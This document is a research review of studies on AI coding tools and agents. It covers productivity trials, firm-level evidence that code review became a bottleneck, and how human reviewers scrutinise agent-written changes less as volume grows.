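An observational study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 found a larger effect (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*). The researchers could not run a trial because nearly everyone already had Copilot, so they compared each engineer's weeks with Copilot to the same engineer's weeks without it, adjusting for hours spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heaviest use and 39% more in weeks of moderate use.

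Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations. Pull requests that touched seven or more files increased most, by 70%, which suggests that engineers were not merely cutting their work into smaller pieces. Teammates' output barely changed, which is evidence against a deadline driving the whole team. Use of Microsoft's AI tools in Word, Excel and similar programs did not predict more pull requests.

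Still, none of this rules out that engineers use Copilot more when their work is already going well. Copilot makes more suggestions when people type more code, so a week spent building a well-understood feature will count as heavy use, while a week with the same hours in the editor spent hunting for one bug may not. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' changes in heavy-use weeks. Heilman and colleagues correctly point out that engineers were not simply taking time away from reviewing, but reviews would also increase if these were good weeks in general.

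### Why the results differ

| Study | Developers and code | AI tools | Result with AI | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers, everyday work | Code completion | 26% more output | Pull requests |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 engineers, unfamiliar code | Completion and editing, 2024 | 21% less time | Time until the tests passed |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts, their own mature projects | Chat and early agents, early 2025 | 19% more time | Author's time, including corrections after review |
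| Becker and colleagues | 10 of the same experts | Newer agents, late 2025 | 18% less time | Author's time |
| Heilman and colleagues | 16,223 engineers, everyday work | Copilot in code editors, 2025 | 40.5% more output, not randomized | Pull requests completed within 28 days |

Some of the disagreement disappears when we put the results in the same units. A developer who finishes 26% more tasks in the same hours spends 21% less time on each, so Cui and colleagues and Paradis and colleagues report almost the same gain. METR's 2025 result is the outlier. Its confidence interval does not overlap with that of Cui and colleagues even after conversion, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the difference.

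Familiarity with the code probably explains part of the difference. Google's engineers had to find their way around code they had never seen, and AI can help with that. METR's developers already knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. General experience is a weaker explanation. Less experienced developers gained more in the trials Cui and colleagues analysed, but Paradis and colleagues found no clear difference by seniority.

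The age and size of the code may also matter. Several METR developers said that AI performed poorly on large projects, but METR's later trial gives this idea little support. The new recruits worked on more varied projects, some of them smaller and newer, but their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers' gain. The trial doesn't refute the idea either, because the intervals are wide and the held-back tasks could have distorted both figures.

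Better tools don't fully explain the results, because the oldest tools, in the experiments of Cui and colleagues, produced a clear gain. The kind of tool may matter as much as its quality. Code completion offers a short suggestion where the developer is typing, and she can often judge it at a glance. An agent may change several files at once, so she has to work out what it did before accepting or rejecting the changes. Early agents may have been good enough to attempt large changes but not reliable enough to save more time than the checking took. None of these studies compared the two kinds of tool directly, so this explanation is a guess.

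Since then, models have improved and developers have had more practice. At one company, he and his colleagues found that the gains kept growing as developers used AI more. METR's later trial can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because the returning developers had both more practice and better models.

### The reviewer outside the experiment

METR's 2025 trial came closest to including review. The developers in the trial submitted their changes to the projects as usual, and their recorded time included corrections they made after a colleague commented. They spent 15 minutes on these corrections with AI and nine minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The recorded time did not include the time the colleague spent reviewing.

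This omission matters because a developer can save time by leaving the checking to someone else. The developers in METR's trial said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, so they did much of the checking themselves. In the 100-minute example, a developer who skipped the 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up would have appeared 11 minutes faster. The trial would have recorded this as an improvement, even though a colleague might then have needed 20 minutes to find the same problems in unfamiliar code.

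AI could also save the reviewer time. Some developers in METR's later trial said AI changed how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, and more of either might make their code easier to review. Measuring only the author's time would also miss that benefit.

Counting pull requests can also mislead when developers with and without AI share the same reviewers. Suppose those reviewers can approve 100 changes a week, and two equal groups of developers submit 50 each. One group gets AI and now submits 60. If the reviewers approve changes from both groups at the same rate, they approve on average 54.5 from the AI group and 45.5 from the other. The trial would show that AI raised finished output by 20%, but the company still finishes 100 changes a week, because the AI group's 4.5 extra approvals are offset by 4.5 fewer for the other group.

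The results of Cui and colleagues don't show that this happened, and it would not have happened if reviewers had time to spare. But the example shows that a trial can produce a positive result for individual developers even when review is a severe bottleneck. A trial could avoid the problem by giving AI to whole teams that do their own reviewing, then measuring what each team finishes and how much time its reviewers spend. Company-wide records already include some of this information. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that review times increased when developers adopted agents.

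## From code written to software shipped

If human review limits output, a firm that adopts coding agents should write much more code than it ships, and its changes should take longer to review. Testing this requires records of many people's work, not trials on single developers. Two large 2026 studies used such records, one from public GitHub projects and the other from hundreds of firms. In both, finished output rose far less than the amount of code written. At the firms, changes also took 56% longer to go from submission to approval.

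### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who started using an AI coding tool in 2022 or 2025. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, supervised agents that edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request. They estimate that the three generations together raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

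A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate these effects, because developers often try a new tool when they are already busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who was also busy. For someone who first used Claude Code on 10 June 2025, for example, they looked for developers who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and never adopted any of the tools in the study. Among these, they chose the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. The estimated effect is the change in the adopter's activity minus the change in the matched developer's.

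They took partners from a year earlier because by 2025 many developers were using AI without leaving a public trace, and a partner from 2025 might have been one of them. Developers who still avoided AI may also have been less active in general. But this method counts anything else that made developers busier in 2025 than in 2024 as an effect of AI.

To see how much bias remained, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear effect on commits after the first few weeks. Adopting Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of that rise may be real, because Docker may help developers, so they treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Commits rose by 109% with supervised agents, so most of that gain would remain even if the bias were that large.

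| Change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +183% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +12% |

The evidence for extra releases is much weaker. Releases rose by 20% with supervised agents, 12% with Docker and 10% with autocomplete, and chance could explain the difference between supervised agents and Docker. Docker may make releasing software easier, so some of its 12% may be a real effect. But if all of it is bias, supervised agents raised releases by only about 8%.

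The 180% figure adds up effects measured on different groups. The 36% for autocomplete comes from people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, while the 109% for supervised agents and 34% for autonomous ones come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

Each estimate also averages individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, and the most active quarter made 62% more. If we weight each group by its earlier number of commits, total commits rose by about 70% rather than 109%.

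The release figures include only developers who had made a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, that is 2,800 of the 17,346 adopters in the commit figures. Demirer and colleagues found a similar decline from code to releases among developers at every level of activity, so the difference between the two groups probably doesn't explain the decline.

### Where the gain disappears

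Most of the gain is lost before a colleague would normally see the change. With supervised agents, lines of code rose to about 8.4 times their earlier level and pull requests to about 1.65 times, which implies roughly five times as many lines per pull request. The drop from pull requests to releases is much smaller, from 1.65 times to 1.2 times.

Some of the early loss may come from agents writing wordier code. Demirer and colleagues accept that this could inflate the counts of lines and files, but a release counts once regardless of its length, so wordiness can't explain why releases rose less than pull requests. Developers may also discard much of what agents write, or check and rewrite it before they submit it. That checking is human review in a broad sense, but a company couldn't relieve developers of it by hiring more reviewers.

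Even the later drop is only partly an effect of review. Between a pull request and a release, someone has to merge the change, combine it with other work and decide that a new version is worth publishing. In many public projects, the person who wrote a change also merges it. Across GitHub, the number of merged pull requests has risen well above its earlier trend since early 2025, so a good deal of the extra work is being merged.

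The elasticity of 0.25 estimated by Demirer and colleagues is weaker evidence of a review bottleneck than it may appear. They did not measure human effort at each stage. They assumed that every stage had the same elasticity and the same weight on code, then chose the two values that best reproduced the decline across the six autocomplete figures. The low elasticity follows mainly from the large early drop, from 228% more lines to 51% more files. If wordy code caused part of that drop, human effort was less of a limit than the estimate implies. They call the model highly stylised and the result suggestive.

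They also tested the fitted model on supervised agents, assuming that the agents only wrote lines of code. The model underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. This is consistent with agents also helping with later steps, so the loss between writing and shipping could shrink as agents take over more of the work.

### More apps, but no more use

A release can still be software that nobody wants, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before mid-2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Play Store had been shrinking for years, but new apps there recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no such increase.

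Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Among new Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

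Code review probably has little to do with this, since these apps had already been published. Many may have been poor, or users may not have found them among so many others. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. They also have no data on software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, where customers are often already waiting for a new feature.

### Inside 655 firms

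Chen and Stratton come closer to testing the bottleneck claim because they could see what happened during review. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. Jellyfish combines records from GitHub, staff calendars, AI tools and Jira, where teams list the features and fixes they plan to make. Each item in Jira is called an issue, and it counts as resolved once the code is running in the live product.

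The paper's November 2026 version covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026), a German podcast episode about it. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the paper's main results. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though Chen and Stratton describe the last increase as borderline. Finished work, measured by resolved issues, therefore grew just under a third as much as code.

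Review slowed at the same time, with the time from submission to approval rising by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, active review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the firms let more faults through. However, Jira bug reports are only a rough measure of missed faults, and the data do not include outages.

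Firms also moved people's time towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. At those rates, an engineer who used to spend three hours coding for every hour of review would spend 41 fewer minutes coding and 26 more minutes reviewing, so review would take up almost two thirds of the time saved.

Review labour rose 43.4% while pull requests rose 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. Most of the added delay therefore probably came from changes waiting in a queue or going back to their authors for corrections, rather than from reviewers spending longer reading them. These conclusions depend on how well Chen and Stratton could estimate labour from activity records.

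Chen and Stratton estimated these effects by combining many comparisons between firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts in March and another in September. The change at the second firm between those months is used to estimate what would have happened at the first without agents. If resolved issues rise by 5% at the first firm and 2% at the second, the estimated effect is three percentage points.

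The method works only if early, late and non-adopting firms would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth. But a new head of engineering might buy AI agents and change the review rules in the same month, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effect of the new rules.

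The August version, which covered 718 firms with data only up to March 2026, gave a less encouraging result. Code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but resolved issues did not rise significantly. Chen and Stratton ruled out a gain of more than 12%, yet their November estimate is above that limit. Five more months of data and a different set of firms evidently changed the result, perhaps because agents had improved or firms had learned to use them better. Neither version gives a stable figure for how much of the extra code turns into finished work.

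### Reviewers who know the code

Woodruff reports that 82.8% of the reviews in the November data came from someone already familiar with the code. A firm with 200 engineers may have only three who know its payroll system. If agents double the number of changes to that system, the other 197 can't easily help review them, and neither can new hires until they learn the system.

One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week. The account appears in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version. A company-wide count of reviewers would not show such a bottleneck.

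The 82.8% doesn't prove that only these people could have done the reviews. Managers naturally choose whoever will take the least time, and under pressure they could ask someone else, who would take longer or understand less. Agents could also make the shortage worse. Developers learn code by writing it, so one who asks an agent to build something may know it little better than a stranger would.

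Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases are equivalent to annual growth of about 10% and 35%.

The model assumes that code needs review before it becomes output, so these figures aren't independent evidence of a bottleneck. They indicate how much a bottleneck would matter if the assumption is right. Neither study tested whether firms ship more when they gain review capacity.

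Woodruff takes the results as good news. He had expected teams under pressure to approve changes with little scrutiny, but these firms appear to have reviewed more thoroughly, and he thinks the gap between code and output comes largely from reviewers catching bad work. On this view, the 341.4% figure could tempt companies to rush reviews. A company can shorten approval times by making changes easier to understand or by telling reviewers to approve faster, and its dashboard would look the same either way. Woodruff also notes that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

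### Figures from companies with something to sell

Many claims about the bottleneck come from companies that sell tools for measuring or speeding up software work. These companies often have large, recent samples, but they usually study their own customers and compare teams that chose to use AI with teams that didn't.

Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports June 2025 figures for 1,255 teams, collected by the engineering analytics vendor Faros AI. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but review took 91% longer. The pattern resembles the one Chen and Stratton found. However, Faros did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it heavily may also be younger, better funded or working on newer code.

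Some figures that look alarming can be consistent with teams shipping more software. Hyrax (2026), another vendor, cites a Jellyfish benchmark in which the number of AI-assisted pull requests doubled while the share that were merged fell from about 80% to 60%. If 100 pull requests became 200, the number merged still rose from 80 to 120. Smith (2026), in *Plandek Data*, reports that among customers of Plandek, which also tracks software delivery, the heaviest users of agents raised output by 50% in six months while delivery time barely improved. Delivery time measures how long each change takes, so a team that finishes three changes a week instead of two delivers 50% more even if each change still takes five days.

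Vendors also disagree with Chen and Stratton about changes in pull request size. Faros reported an increase of 154%, and DX, which sells developer-productivity measurement, reported a near doubling among its customers in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the August data. The disagreement matters because larger pull requests would be a simple explanation for slower review, but the vendors' figures don't separate the effect of AI from differences between teams.

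CircleCI, which sells automated software building and testing, has newer data. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from its newsletter Confident Commit, draws on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Activity on unmerged branches had risen 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering faster. This is good evidence that unfinished work is piling up, but weaker evidence about the cause, because a record of automated runs doesn't show whether a change is waiting for a reviewer, a correction or a decision to drop it.

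Surveys have a different weakness, since they record what people believe about their teams. *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed* recounts a 2024 report by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, in which a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. DORA attributed the declines to larger code changes. But higher adoption also went with faster code review, the opposite of what Chen and Stratton later found. These answers date from before most teams had coding agents, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

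In Atlassian's 2026 survey, developers reported mixed gains from AI tools and growing frustration with them. Harris (2026), in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, reports the conclusion that companies need to fix friction in their workflows. That may be true, but Atlassian has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells Jira and other tools for organising work.

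*AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) also comes from a business, LeadDev, which runs conferences for engineering managers. It takes its main figures from Demirer and colleagues, but their finding of 20% more releases with supervised agents doesn't support the title. Some other blogs attribute a 19% slowdown to LinearB, which sells engineering analytics, but the figure comes from METR's trial of 16 developers.

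Vendors can also have reasons to report success. *Big Tech Engineering Performance Rose 150% Per Developer Over 18 Months* scores 137,592 commits from the public projects of six technology organisations, using a measure designed by its publisher, Navigara, which sells performance measurement. The score counts merged code, so it can rise by 150% without users getting much more.

The two academic studies have some ties to this business. Demirer and colleagues used confidential data from Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Chen and Stratton relied on Jellyfish for data and have also written for its website, where *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* describes their research. They state that Jellyfish checked their manuscript only for confidential information. Unlike most vendors, both teams explain their comparisons in enough detail for others to criticise them.

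### Why else output might lag

Agents might be sending reviewers worse drafts as well as more of them. Pipeline Mag draws this conclusion from the August version, in which the share of pull requests where a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to 25%. At those rates, if a firm went from opening 100 pull requests a month to 123, the number sent back would rise from 13 to about 31. The number that pass without corrections would rise only from 87 to 92, even though the firm writes far more code.

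This would explain the weak growth in output very well. But reviewers might also ask for more changes because they trust agents less, even if the code is just as good. If the drafts are worse, review can still be the bottleneck, because each change needs more of it. A firm with too many good drafts needs more reviewing, but if the drafts are bad, it might gain more from better agents or from authors who check their work before submitting it.

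Stricter rules could slow review even if the code were as good as before. An engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. A rule like this should mainly lengthen the time code waits for one of the few people who can approve it. In the November data, however, waiting and active review lengthened by almost the same percentage, so a shortage of authorised approvers probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Stricter rules and worse code also partly overlap as explanations, since this company wrote its rule because of faulty AI code.

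Firms may have had no more useful work to do. Agents let them build things that were never worth a developer's time, and a reviewer may reasonably leave such a change until next week. Weak demand could therefore lengthen waiting times as well as hold down output. This explanation fits the app stores, where more apps were released but didn't attract more users. It fits the firms less well, because their reviewers wrote more comments on each change and spent more time reviewing overall, which they would be unlikely to do for work nobody wanted. A good test would be whether urgent fixes also wait longer than before. If they do, weak demand isn't the reason.

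Counting Jira issues might also understate output, because an issue can be a one-line correction or a month's work, and teams with agents might do more within each one. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change, so issues probably didn't get bigger. Quality could still have improved through more thorough tests or clearer documentation, which may not appear in an issue's description. The count could also overstate output if agents make it easy to record and close many trivial issues.

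Other parts of the job may also hold output back. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings, coordinate with colleagues and wait for reviews. This matters more for the GitHub study, because Demirer and colleagues inferred a human limit from the decline between stages, and meetings would produce a similar decline. In the study of firms, Chen and Stratton measured longer reviews directly, although meetings can slow the same firms too.

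Finally, the shortfall may be temporary. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in American manufacturing, using census data from 2017 and 2021. At first, factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable, and accumulated more half-finished goods. The gains came later, and older businesses lost the most early on. Unreviewed pull requests resemble those half-finished goods, though a software team can reorganise its work much faster than a factory can replace its machines.

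Other research hints at similar delays. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a gap between reported and measured gains from AI, which they attribute to revenue that has yet to arrive. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* asks whether the decline that Demirer and colleagues found is a fundamental limit or a sign that companies still work as they did before agents. Demirer leans towards the second explanation. Interviewed by Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, he recommends smaller teams and moving people to later steps, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software.

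The shift of labour towards review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied looks like the beginning of such an adjustment. The higher output in the November version could also reflect this adjustment, but better agents would explain it equally well. Among Claude Code's earliest users, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits levelled off for months, then rose sharply when a stronger model came out, which suggests that practice contributed less than the model did. To find out how much firms can gain by reorganising review, researchers would need to follow firms that reorganise it while keeping the same agents.

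## How reviewers behave under load

At the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, pull requests rose by about a third, and engineers shifted part of their time to reviewing them. He et al. followed a company where pull requests tripled, far more than a similar shift in engineers' time could absorb. Each reviewer there commented on about as many changes as before but approved many more without commenting, and the company left a growing share of reviews to machines.

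### A company that doubled its output

The mid-sized company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. He et al. obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and found that the company reached its target in the tenth month.

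By April 2026 the company was getting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (a person wrote at least one comment) | 39% | 21% |
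| A silent approval (a person approved without comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39% to 21%, but on more of them in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, so the number with reviewer comments rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer doubled. On the same scale, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

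This is what we would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and handled everything else more quickly. But a reviewer may also approve without comment because she read all 60 lines carefully and found nothing wrong, or because an AI reviewer had already pointed out the missing test she would have mentioned. He and colleagues counted comments and did not observe reading, so their figures can't distinguish these cases from approvals given after only a glance.

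Part of the decline also came from a change in policy. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so human reviewers did not choose to skip them.

### What reverts miss

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. If lighter review had let many more faults through, that share should have risen. He et al. take the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out other harms.

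Before a team reverts a change, somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. If an invoice program rounds tax the wrong way, the team may not notice until the annual audit. By then other code depends on the change, so the team will write a fix instead of reverting it.

He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the week after merging a change that the company had labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a fix in the same repository than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more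 likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. This comparison follows only the same developer over a week or two, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repairs months later.

More defects can escape review even when the share of faulty changes stays the same. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a month, of which 5% are faulty. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, they stop four and let one through. With agents, the team receives 300 changes a month, again 5% faulty, and its hurried reviewers catch only 60%. They stop nine of the 15 faulty changes and let six through. If they had still caught 80%, three would have escaped, so the higher volume triples the number of escaped defects and the weaker checking then doubles it.

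Suppose the team reverted the one fault that escaped in the first case, which is one revert per 100 changes. In the second case, it reverts three of the six escaped faults, repairs two and hasn't yet found the last. The revert rate is still 1%, or three per 300 changes, although the number of escaped faults has risen sixfold.

To keep escapes at one a month, reviewers would have to catch 14 of the 15 faulty changes, or 93%. If they still caught only 60%, the agents' fault rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. The team might reasonably accept six escapes a month instead, since it now also receives 285 sound changes a month rather than 95. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a mobile game but not for a payroll system.

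Incident records would be a better measure than reverts, but the available figures are weak. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, an analytics vendor, showing that incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams went from low to high AI adoption. If that figure is right, it reflects harm that revert counts miss. But Faros did not assign AI at random, and teams may have changed what they record as an incident.

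### Habituation or justified trust

A reviewer who has approved forty agent-written changes without trouble may read the forty-first less carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects over about seven months in 2025. They split each person's reviews, 11,429 in total, into an early and a late period.

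Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early period to 36.8% in the late one. The rates are low because a reviewer can also leave comments without approving or rejecting. The rise was larger between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments attached to lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over time, 52% of reviewers approved more often and 28% less often.

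Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people stop checking properly after many uneventful approvals. The main alternative is that reviewers were right to relax because the agents had improved. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025.

Two of their checks narrow the possibilities but don't decide between these two explanations. Later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones, so the work had not obviously become easier. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. They treated agents' work differently, but they would do that under either explanation.

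The case for habituation therefore depends mostly on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, and Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely gained trust would keep inspecting as closely as before. This is unconvincing, because the number of comments depends on how many problems reviewers find as well as how hard they look. Even a reviewer who reads every line has little to write about a flawless change. If agents improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall, most of all for reviewers who happened to receive the best code.

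Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date, and found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the passing months. If approval had risen only because agents improved, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer's count also rises over time, and the typical reviewer in the data did only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

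There is good evidence that reviewers changed how they treated agents' work, but only weak evidence about why. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality. Researchers could settle this by tracing which approved changes later turned out to be faulty, or by planting known faults in early and late reviews. If reviewers caught the same share of faults with fewer comments, they would have become more efficient rather than careless.

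### Speed, rare faults and trust in machines

Psychologists and engineers studied inspection long before coding agents existed, and their experiments often had a known number of faults to find, which the GitHub records lack.

Speed is the most obvious problem. In 2006 Jason Cohen, whose company SmartBear sold a code-review tool, published an analysis of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Simple code may explain part of this, since people read it quickly and it has fewer defects. Kemerer and Paulk dealt with this better in 2009, using records from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own work, and allowing for differences in ability. Reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code.

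At 200 lines an hour, a change of 1,000 lines takes five hours to review. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) reports that pull requests at Salesforce regularly exceeded 1,000 lines and 20 files after AI tools raised the volume of code by about 30%. A reviewer who finishes a 1,000-line change in 40 minutes is reading 1,500 lines an hour. That speed may be reasonable if half of the change is generated test data, but she can't be reviewing the code the way the programmers in Kemerer and Paulk's study did.

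People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the finger by people used to pressing "no", and the effect mostly disappeared once volunteers could correct their last answer. A result that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe published in 2013 is harder to explain away. They added mammograms to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists missed 12% when they read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer.

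This complicates the idea of justified trust. If agents write better code, reviewers meet fewer faults and may then catch a smaller share of those that remain, so it would be wrong to assume that reviewers who used to catch 80% of faults still do. Better code would still be a clear gain. In the baggage experiment, people missed 16% of tools when one image in ten had one and 30% when one in a hundred did, but the number of misses fell from 16 to three per 1,000 images.

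Automated help can also make people less alert, an effect researchers call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 with students who watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Those students noticed 59% of the events the aid failed to point out, while students with no aid noticed 97% of the same events.

Workload makes this worse. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to supervise an automatic system that sometimes failed to correct engine faults. People caught its failures well when they had nothing else to do, but missed many more when they also had to steer and manage fuel, especially if the system had been steadily reliable until then. A programmer with her own feature to finish and six AI-written changes to review is in a similar position. At He and colleagues' company, an AI reviewer had usually reviewed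 the code first, and if it left no comment, she might take that as a sign the code was clean.

None of these experiments involved working out what a colleague's program was for. Spotting a tool in a bag or a gauge needle out of place takes seconds, while code review is mostly comprehension. It seems safe to expect that reviewers will catch a smaller share of faults when they are hurried, rarely find any, and see an automated review first, but these experiments can't be used to estimate how much smaller.

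### Watching people check AI output

Few experiments have yet tested how people check AI output. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes the closest one in software, in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The experts focused on what the model had pointed out and found more of the minor problems, but not more of the serious ones. They were no more confident and saved no time, which is discouraging for teams that hope AI review will relieve their reviewers. The experiment showed no sign that the model's help made the experts careless.

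Another experiment, outside software, tests more directly whether good AI makes people try less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters given better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those given worse AI. If reviewers behave the same way, they could check the work of better agents less carefully, offsetting part of the improvement.

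*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests on GitHub with 5,574 human-written ones in the same projects. People took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests in each group, but on the agent-written ones they mostly shared the work with AI reviewers. Of the pull requests that got any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones.

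Instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing test, made up 26% of human comments on agent-written changes and under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these and other commands to machines, people who took part in a review wrote about 1.4 comments per agent-written change and 2.4 per human-written one. These counts include remarks such as "thanks", so the number of real criticisms is lower. But a reviewer has to notice that something is broken before telling an agent to fix it, so excluding instructions understates how much people examined the changes.

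*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 programmers about how they check AI-written code before running it. 25% said they read every line thoroughly, about 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often, with a moderately strong correlation of −0.53. Both measures are self-reported, and careful readers may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with reading still catching bugs.

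Reading code also doesn't guarantee understanding it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in that result. AI review doesn't seem to make the volume feel manageable either. Of the 2,590 people who answered the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI to review code, but heavier users did not report less difficulty with volume. Interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, which could hide a benefit.

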